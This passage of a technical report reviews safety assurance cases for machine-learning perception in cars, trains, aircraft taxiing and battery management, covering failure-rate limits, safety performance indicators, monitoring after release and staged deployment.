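Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and used earlier research to set the limits on misses and false detections. They checked that the 93% was achievable, but they didn't derive any of these limits from a tolerable number of injuries. The four-second trigger has better support because they compared it with braking distances at different speeds.

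SMIRK's limit of 7% is looser than the carmaker's 5% in the running example. Its measured 3.2% would meet the 5% limit but not the stricter 2.5% limit, which allows for less attentive drivers.

The largest unresolved step is moving from the simulator to a real road. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect its requirements to carry over, but say the work on data and deployment would change the most. The simulated roads are almost empty, so the network has very little to mistake for a person. Every simulated pedestrian also has the same radar signature. In earlier work, some of the same researchers ran very similar scenarios in two simulators and got considerably different results, so the evidence might not even transfer to another simulator.

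### A safety target without a detector

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) considers a camera system that looks for obstacles ahead of driverless freight trains travelling at up to 75 mph. The dangerous failure is reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle, and the paper sets a limit of one such failure per 10 million hours. This limit comes from earlier research on rail safety levels, where the reasoning is that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

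Their argument that the design would meet the limit has three steps:

1. Each module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles independently, both miss 0.16%.
2. The train has three modules and brakes unless all three report a clear track. They all miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion.
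3. An obstacle or a badly degraded image occurs twice a day. The rate of dangerous failures is therefore 2/24 × 0.0016³, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, nearly 300 times better than the limit.

(For a single module, the same calculation gives about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, but the error doesn't affect the final result.)

Nobody built or tested this detector. The 4% miss rate is an assumption, informed by published reports that suggest neither kind of channel currently gets below 2%. The conclusion hardly depends on this figure, because by the same arithmetic, even channels that each missed 10% of obstacles would just meet the limit.

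Whether the six channels fail independently matters far more. If all six miss the same obstacle once in 830,000 encounters, for whatever reason, that uses up the whole allowance. Showing with 95% confidence that such failures are rarer than this would take about 2.5 million encounters without one. At two encounters a day, one train would need about 3,400 years.

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test of independence instead. They would identify which pixels each channel relied on for its answers and check whether the two sets are related. This is a weak substitute because two channels can rely on different pixels and both overlook a dark object on dark ballast, and a sample of ordinary size would be unlikely to reveal a shared weakness this rare. Gleirscher and colleagues also point out that the European railway standard accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware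 faults, so they would rely on ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products.

They do specify some results that would count against the network. Testers would draw random pictures of obstacles from a large collection until every type the network recognises had appeared. If too many pictures fitted none of those types, or if the channels turned out to be related, the developer would have to retrain or redesign the network.

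German researchers have worked on a more complete rail case. The safe.trAIn project set out to create a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train, according to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023). *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) examines one of the train's components, a network that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. The paper breaks each concern about the network into requirements that engineers can verify.

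Human drivers' performance could provide a threshold for a driverless train's obstacle detector. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of how quickly drivers reacted to obstacles and how far away the obstacles were. The experiments varied the train's speed and the obstacle's size and colour contrast. EU rules allow a simplified safety approval for a system whose functions and interfaces are similar to those of the driver it replaces. A developer could therefore require the detector to notice obstacles at least as far away as drivers do, without first estimating a tolerable accident rate.

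### Test results without a safety target

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues built a system that reads airport signs as an aircraft taxis (*Runway Sign Classifier*, 2023). It could warn the crew or trigger automatic braking if the aircraft was about to cross a holding line without permission. Their top claim is that the system can meet the objectives for aviation software at level C, the middle of the five levels.

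The system has two networks of different designs. Different people built them in different programming languages and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the boxes the networks draw around a sign. It blocks the output if the networks classify the sign differently, or if the boxes' overlap is less than 32% of the total area they cover.

The researchers chose 32% so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time, rather than basing it on how often a wrong reading could be allowed to reach the crew. The limit is also generous. Two boxes of the same size can be offset by half their width and still pass, because the overlap is a third of their combined area. If both networks miss a sign completely, the monitor has no boxes to compare.

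Dmitriev and colleagues met 14 of the 23 objectives they analysed directly, and four more by testing the networks without the aircraft's hardware. They justified the other five, including two on test coverage, by citing the two networks and the monitor. The case therefore depends heavily on the networks failing independently, as the rail case does. But both networks learned from simulated images, so they might perform poorly on the same features of a real airport.

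One of the networks achieved a perfect average precision on its simulated test images. This is little evidence of robustness, since a test that a network passes perfectly can't show where it begins to fail. The researchers left stability, robustness and out-of-domain detection for later work. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh et al., 2024), a separate study, shows why robustness needs testing. It found that a network Airbus is developing for taxiing was considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast.

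*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* reports a robustness experiment but gives no threshold for passing it. It examines how an independent assessor might evaluate a network that estimates a battery's remaining charge from voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat or release gas into the passenger compartment. An assurance case would have to claim that faulty readings won't cause such an underestimate.

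A computer stores each reading as 64 bits. The researchers forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 while the battery discharged, and compared the network's estimates with those from the original data. They tested 372 combinations, covering 62 bits, three inputs and two kinds of fault. Some faults caused large errors. Voltage faults did the most harm and temperature faults the least, even though bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs. The amount a fault changed the data was therefore not a reliable guide to how much it affected the estimates in this test.

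Some faults also had no effect at first. With one voltage bit stuck at 1, the estimates were unaffected until the charge fell below about 44%, so a test on a nearly full battery would have missed the fault. The network receives voltage on a scale from 0 to 1, and this bit is already 1 in the upper half of that scale. When the reading falls to 0.4, the fault turns it into 1.6.

A simple range check would catch a reading of 1.6, but some faults produce wrong values within the range. A proposed conventional monitor would use voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates, but it has not yet been evaluated. A failed voltage sensor could cause errors in both the network and the monitor.

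The data came from a real lithium-ion cell, but only while it discharged at 25°C. Overcharging happens while a battery charges. The researchers believe their results also illustrate charging, but a full case would need evidence for this, as well as evidence from hot, cold and ageing batteries.

### A case built on audits

Chen and colleagues wrote their case with the British company Wayve, whose AV2.0 system uses a single neural network for the whole driving task. They use Assurance 2.0, which requires explicit reasons and defeaters. They replace the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with the claim that it meets all its requirements, and add a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct.

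They then divide the work into 15 stages, from gathering requirements to maintaining cars on the road. For each stage, they ask whether the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation are suitable, and how anyone has checked each one. This produces at least 150 smaller arguments, and they publish three groups of them.

In the published parts, the evidence consists of documents and checks on those documents. For example, the claim that the testers are competent is supported by their CVs and by reports confirming that each person has suitable qualifications and experience. The claim that monitoring after release is adequate is supported by written procedures that have passed an audit. The published parts include no failure rates, robustness scores or pass marks.

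Competent testers make a good test more likely, but a reviewer could accept every CV and audit report and still not know whether the car stops for pedestrians in fog. The structure has a place for this information, because test results count as materials. However, Chen and colleagues publish only materials from the requirements phase, and their tables list no defeaters. They acknowledge that their qualitative checks are not enough for complex evidence and plan to develop numerical ones.

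### The five cases compared

| Case | Operational profile | Limit derived from a hazard | Data from the real environment | What would overturn the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | No; compares its mix of pedestrians with Swedish road deaths | No; adapted from earlier work | No; simulator | Not stated; lists known weaknesses |
| Freight train | Only an assumed two events a day | Yes; one failure per 10 million hours | None; no detector tested | Unrecognised types of obstacle, or related channels |
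| Runway signs | No; lists conditions without their frequency in service | No; set to keep the system available | No; two simulators | Not stated |
| Battery charge | No | No limit set | Partly; a real cell, discharging at 25°C | Not stated |
| Self-driving car | None published | None published | None published | Defeaters are part of the method, but none published |

None of the five cases has the full operational profile needed to calculate a failure rate in service with a model like the one by Dong and colleagues. Two cases have working image detectors, but the only case with a limit derived from a hazard has no detector. This may be partly because different specialists derive limits and build detectors. Pai's calculation for a similar airport-sign system shows that an engineer can, at least on paper, derive a limit for the network from a tolerable rate of missed warnings.

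Stating in advance what would overturn a case takes much less work than collecting real data. For example, Borg and colleagues could have committed to reopening their case if the component missed a pedestrian twice in more than 1% of five-frame sequences. The rate in their own test was 2.3%, so they would have had to reopen it.

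## What must be measured after release?

Once cars with the new detector are on the road, the carmaker can check what it could only assume before, that a detector which copes with artificial fog also copes with real fog. Version 2 missed 4% of pedestrians in artificial fog, and the carmaker claimed that it would miss at most 5% in real fog. If a review of real foggy encounters finds a miss rate near 4%, that supports both the claim and the test. If it finds 8%, the claim is false, and the carmaker should also trust the fog test less when it evaluates its next detector. Service data can also weaken the argument without contradicting any test result, for instance if fog turns out to be twice as common as the carmaker assumed. (The detector's figures are again invented.)

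### Safety performance indicators

The American standard ANSI/UL 4600 requires developers to choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman, who helped write the standard, and Aaron Kane define a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is false, and someone has to correct the argument or the car. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an indicator by itself, because nobody can judge whether 1% is good enough without knowing what the rest of the car does.

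Koopman (2021) gives the example of a claim that a system avoids pedestrians, which depends on narrower claims that it detects them, steers around them and stops if it can't. For the carmaker's detector, four indicators might cover the main assumptions:

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker knows the mix of conditions on the road | Share of pedestrian encounters on wet nights | 25% |
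| Artificial fog affects the detector as real fog does | Miss rate in reviewed encounters in real fog | 5% |
| Drivers react to most pedestrians the detector misses | Share of foggy encounters, including near misses, in which neither car nor driver reacts in time | 0.5% |
| The car rarely meets untested conditions | Share of encounters that the car flags as out-of-domain | 0.9% |

The thresholds have to be set together. If wet nights make up 25% of encounters and dry nights 35%, the detector's overall miss rate is 4.1%. If every out-of-domain encounter is also counted as a miss, as Kläs and colleagues do, the total reaches 5% when 0.9% of encounters are out of domain. An engineer who used the expected mix of conditions, with a miss rate of 3.15%, would have set that limit at 1.9%. With wet nights at 25% and out-of-domain encounters at 1.9%, the worst-case miss rate would be 5.9%, although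 neither indicator had crossed its threshold.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that a claim can also be false while its indicator looks fine. For example, the out-of-domain flag counts only the unfamiliar conditions that the car recognises. Ratiu and colleagues suggest checking the whole set of indicators by looking for crashes that happened without earlier warning from the lower-level indicators.

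UL 4600 requires developers to track leading indicators, such as missed detections, which can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators, such as crash counts, record harm that has already happened and aren't enough on their own. The standard highly recommends comparing the two over time, because a leading indicator is useful only if it predicts harm.

### Counting each condition separately

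A single miss rate for the whole fleet could hide a failure in fog, just as the pooled score did in the original test. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, ran an object detector on a public collection of driving photographs and counted the people it found:

| Condition | People | Found |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 58% |
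| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The detector found only 5 of the 22 people in fog. Even if those 22 results are independent, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. That range is enough to show that the detector does worse in fog than on clear days, but not how much worse.

Mislabelled records also distort small samples more than large ones. Suppose the software that records the weather wrongly labels 1% of the people seen on clear days as seen in fog at dawn. That adds about 42 people to the 22 actually seen in fog at dawn, and the detector found about 27 of the 42. Its apparent detection rate in fog rises from 23% to 50%. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into other conditions, the distortion was moderate where they had plenty of data and obvious where they had little. The carmaker should therefore check its weather records most carefully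 for the rarest conditions.

### Finding failures that nobody has labelled

A pedestrian the detector misses on the road doesn't appear in its log, and pedestrians there haven't been marked in advance as they are in a laboratory test.

The most direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of recordings. The sample has to be random because recordings saved only when the car or driver brakes will leave out pedestrians whom neither noticed. Review is slow because most random recordings show no pedestrian. Reviewers may also miss the same faint figure in the fog that the detector missed. The carmaker can save time by sampling more heavily in fog and at night, then reweighting the results.

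Comparing sensors reveals failures faster. The car can save a recording whenever the radar detects something the size of a person and the camera doesn't. But this leaves out pedestrians both sensors miss. Suppose the radar detects only 60% of the pedestrians the camera misses. A camera that misses 4% of pedestrians will then appear to miss 2.4%, which would meet even the stricter limit of 2.5% for inattentive drivers.

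Later frames can reveal an earlier miss. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 15 metres, software can trace that person back through the recording and check whether they were already visible at 40 metres. This works well for finding late detections, which matter a great deal for braking. It can't find a pedestrian who was never detected, and it may wrongly count someone who had just stepped out from behind a van as a late detection.

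SafeML is a set of statistical methods that detect changes in the inputs rather than individual failures. For example, if 30% of the training pictures but 55% of recent pictures from the road are darker than some brightness level, the two sets differ by 25 percentage points at that level. The largest such gap at any level is one of the distances SafeML uses. The software calculates a distance for each feature of the inputs and raises an alarm if that distance is too large.

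Early work on SafeML left users to decide how many inputs to collect and how far those inputs should be from the training data before triggering the alarm. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) calculate the number of inputs from the size of the difference they want to detect. To set the alarm threshold, they start from the distance between the training data and the inputs that the network got wrong in testing. In a driving simulator, those inputs were further from the training data than the ones it got right. In a second test, on traffic signs, the network classified 99.73% correctly, which left too few errors to study. They therefore treated one type of sign as out of scope, which lowered accuracy to 97.5%. Many of the errors presumably then involved an unfamiliar sign, which is the kind of problem SafeML is best suited to detect.

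Researchers have applied SafeML to tasks as varied as intrusion detection and wind-turbine inspection, according to *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025). Its main limitation is that it does not flag failures in familiar conditions, where Zimmermann and colleagues found most of their detector's misses. Comparing one feature at a time can also miss a new combination of features. For example, dark pictures and reflective jackets might each be as common as before, even though more people now wear the jackets at night. Harmless changes, such as a new camera that records colours differently, can set off false alarms.

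### How many encounters does it take?

Suppose the miss rate was *p*₀ and the carmaker wants to know whether it has risen to *p*₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of labelled encounters it needs is roughly

*n* = [ (1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ]²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.

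| Rise in the miss rate | Labelled encounters | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 8% | 190 | 2 days |
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 8 days |
| 4% to 5% | 2,600 | 4 weeks |
| 1 in a million to 2 in a million | 8 million | 220 years |

With 800 encounters, the carmaker would expect 8 misses if the rate were still 1% and 16 if it had doubled, and would raise the alarm at about 13. The encounters have to be separate and occur in the condition the claim covers. For a claim about fog, the reviewers may wait months for enough foggy days.

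Serious crashes can be found without reviewers, but they are so rare that the size of the fleet limits how quickly their rate can be measured. If 10,000 cars each have one encounter a day, they take more than two years to reach 8 million encounters, and the carmaker will probably have changed the software by then. Monitoring can check the mix of weather within days, and a miss rate of a few per cent within weeks once the right weather arrives. It can't quickly check a claim about deaths, and a first year without any is weak evidence for such a claim.

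A single rare event may not overturn a claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of a limit of one incident per 100 million kilometres, which can only be tested against the history of the whole fleet. If the true rate is exactly at that limit, a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres has a 26% chance of two or more incidents, but only a 2% chance of four or more.

Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms. If the carmaker tests new data at the 5% significance level every week for a year and nothing has changed, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce that risk, it can set a stricter threshold, or require a second sample to confirm the first before it does anything expensive.

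### Eye screening in India

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports a random review of a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Clinics had used the system on more than 600,000 patients, and the researchers checked a random sample of 4,537, under 1% of the total. The system detected 97.0% of the severe cases and correctly cleared 96.4% of the other patients. It graded the severe cases it missed as moderate, so the researchers counted none of them as clinically important misses.

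Earlier tests had suggested that such systems could be this accurate. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* reports that an algorithm tested on images from Thailand's national screening programme detected 97% of cases that needed referral and cleared 96% of the rest. The service data from India support that claim only loosely, because the Thai test also counted moderate disease and the two studies may not have used the same software.

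The number of severe cases also matters more than the total sample size. If 5% of the sampled patients had severe disease (an invented figure), the 97% would be based on about 227 people, and the true rate could be anywhere from 94% to 99%.

Another retinal system did much worse when the conditions changed. Its developers had used photographs that clinical experts took in hospitals, with fixed cameras and dilated pupils. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested it on 11,199 people in India, using photographs that field workers took from house to house, with handheld cameras and undilated pupils. It identified only 63% of the eyes that needed referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged needed it. A claim about hospital photographs therefore doesn't extend to household screening, though it may still hold in hospitals. A simple indicator, such as the camera model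 recorded with each picture, could have revealed the change before anyone relied on the results.

### Releasing in stages

A carmaker can limit the harm from a wrong claim by starting with a few cars. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the reasoning for airliners. All the aircraft of one type may make over 100 million flights, while flight tests before certification might cover 1,000. Those tests can't justify operating the aircraft for their whole lifetime, but the first decision only has to cover perhaps six months with a small fleet. Six months without a failure then help to justify another six with a larger fleet.

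By the same arithmetic, if the detector goes through 3,000 encounters with no dangerous failure, the carmaker can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 leads to one. If the first release covers 1,000 encounters, the carmaker should expect at most about one such failure. A full release with 10 million encounters a year could produce up to 10,000 a year. Salako and Muhammad describe a similar staged release for driverless cars, in which the size of each stage depends on a conservative estimate of the chance that it will pass without a failure.

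The stages also need to cover new conditions. A summer trial in a dry city adds cars and miles without testing the claim about fog.

Before the first stage, the carmaker can run the detector in shadow mode, where it processes real camera images but can't apply the brakes. This reveals needless detections and, with human review, missed ones. It doesn't show whether drivers pay less attention once they rely on the system.

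### Keeping the assurance case up to date

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes managing safety proactively throughout a system's life, with a safety case that engineers revise as monitoring data arrive. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a way to calculate how much the risk has changed. Denney and Pai are concerned about practical drift, in which operators gradually relax safeguards to get more out of a system. Because nothing goes wrong at first, nobody notices that the margin of safety is shrinking.

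Their invented example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the runway's centreline while taxiing:

1. One safeguard disconnects the network when it strays too far. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. Together with the other safeguards, this gave a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of running off the side of the runway.
2. To free the runway sooner, the operator lets the network stray further before disconnecting it. By the original standard, the safeguard then fails 4 times in 10 taxi operations. Adding these to the flight tests lowers its estimated success rate to 71%.
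3. The data also suggest that obscured runway markings are more common than expected. The estimated chance of an overrun rises by half, to 2.4 in 100,000, but stays in the same official risk category.
4. The operator also delays emergency braking. The estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original and above the limit, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

The 71% figure is probably too high because it combines results from before and after the operator changed the safeguard. In the ten later operations alone, the safeguard worked only 60% of the time. Ten is a small sample, but the 32 flight tests were of the older version.

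Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a method that responds more sharply to failures. They tested it on a simulated network that detects traffic cones. Confidence in the claim about the network falls as soon as the network misses at least half of the nearby cones in a frame, and recovers slowly as good frames accumulate. They deliberately depart from ordinary probability to make this drop immediate. They also suggest gradually discounting old evidence if no new data arrive. In the simulation, the position of every cone is known, but on a real road the carmaker would first have to find the misses.

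Few organisations seem to have tried any of this. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce.

### What a new version does to old evidence

Retraining can make a detector better overall and still make it miss pedestrians that the old version detected. The old version's miss rate is therefore not evidence of the new version's miss rate. Records of how often fog occurs remain valid because they describe the roads. Data on drivers' reactions may also remain valid, unless the new version changes how much drivers rely on it. To determine which data are still valid, engineers need to know which version produced each result, and UL 4600 requires them to record this.

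The carmaker can compare the two versions with little review work by running version 3 in shadow mode alongside version 2 and reviewing only the encounters where they disagree. Suppose they disagree about 200 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters, and reviewers confirm that version 3 found 130 whom version 2 missed, while version 2 found the other 70. Version 3 is clearly better overall, but the carmaker should look at what the 70 have in common before it releases the update. If most of them are road workers at night, version 3 has a serious new fault despite the average improvement. The comparison can't reveal pedestrians whom both versions missed, so the carmaker still needs a random sample to estimate the new miss rate.

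Earlier operating experience can still support confidence in reliability after a change if the assessor can justify a link to the new situation. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much support it provides when a driverless car moves to a different operating area. In its example, the assessor starts out 80% confident that the car meets its reliability goal and 90% confident that the new area is no harder than the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, confidence in the car's reliability there is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it only to 90%, and more data from the old area would hardly help, because they can't remove the doubt about whether the two areas are comparable. Salako and Muhammad describe similar calculations for changed software, and some of these calculations assume that the change is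 an improvement. The carmaker would need evidence for that assumption, such as the comparison between versions 2 and 3.

### Deciding when to stop

An indicator improves safety only if someone acts on it. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft framework for autonomous robots, matches the response to the kind of signal. A collision or excessive force always triggers a graduated safety procedure, which treats withdrawing the robot's permission to operate separately from physically stopping it. If the surroundings have gradually changed, the robot may work as well as ever, but it was certified for different conditions, so the operator has to recertify it or redefine where it may work. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues list responses ranging from lowering speeds to excluding certain areas or grounding the whole fleet.

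For the pedestrian detector, the rules might look like this, in addition to any reports the law requires:

| Signal | Who acts | Action | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility falls below 100 metres | The car's software | Switches automatic braking off and warns the driver | 1 second |
| Needless braking causes a crash | Duty safety engineer | Checks the fleet for the same fault and, if it recurs, disables the feature remotely | 24 hours |
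| The miss rate in fog is above 5%, beyond sampling error | Head of safety | Stops further release and warns owners | 3 days |
| The miss rate in fog is above 5%, but could be chance | Review team | Labels a second sample | 4 weeks, or the next foggy period |
| Wet nights or flagged inputs exceed their thresholds | Owner of the assurance case | Recalculates the miss rate, then narrows the claim or collects data | 30 days |

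The carmaker should agree on these rules before release, when nobody yet has sales or a reputation to protect. It also needs to test the remote switch-off and authorize the head of safety to use it without asking the sales department.

Even when a claim proves false, leaving the feature on can be safer than switching it off. Suppose the detector misses 8% of pedestrians in fog, and drivers who rely on it fail to react to one in five of those. Neither car nor driver then reacts in 1.6% of encounters, more than three times the 0.5% limit. But if drivers without the aid would fail to react in 5% of foggy encounters, switching it off would increase the risk. The better response might be to warn drivers, stop selling that version and repair it quickly. A driverless car with the same detector has no driver to react when it misses a pedestrian, so its operator should keep the car off foggy roads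 until the repair is ready.
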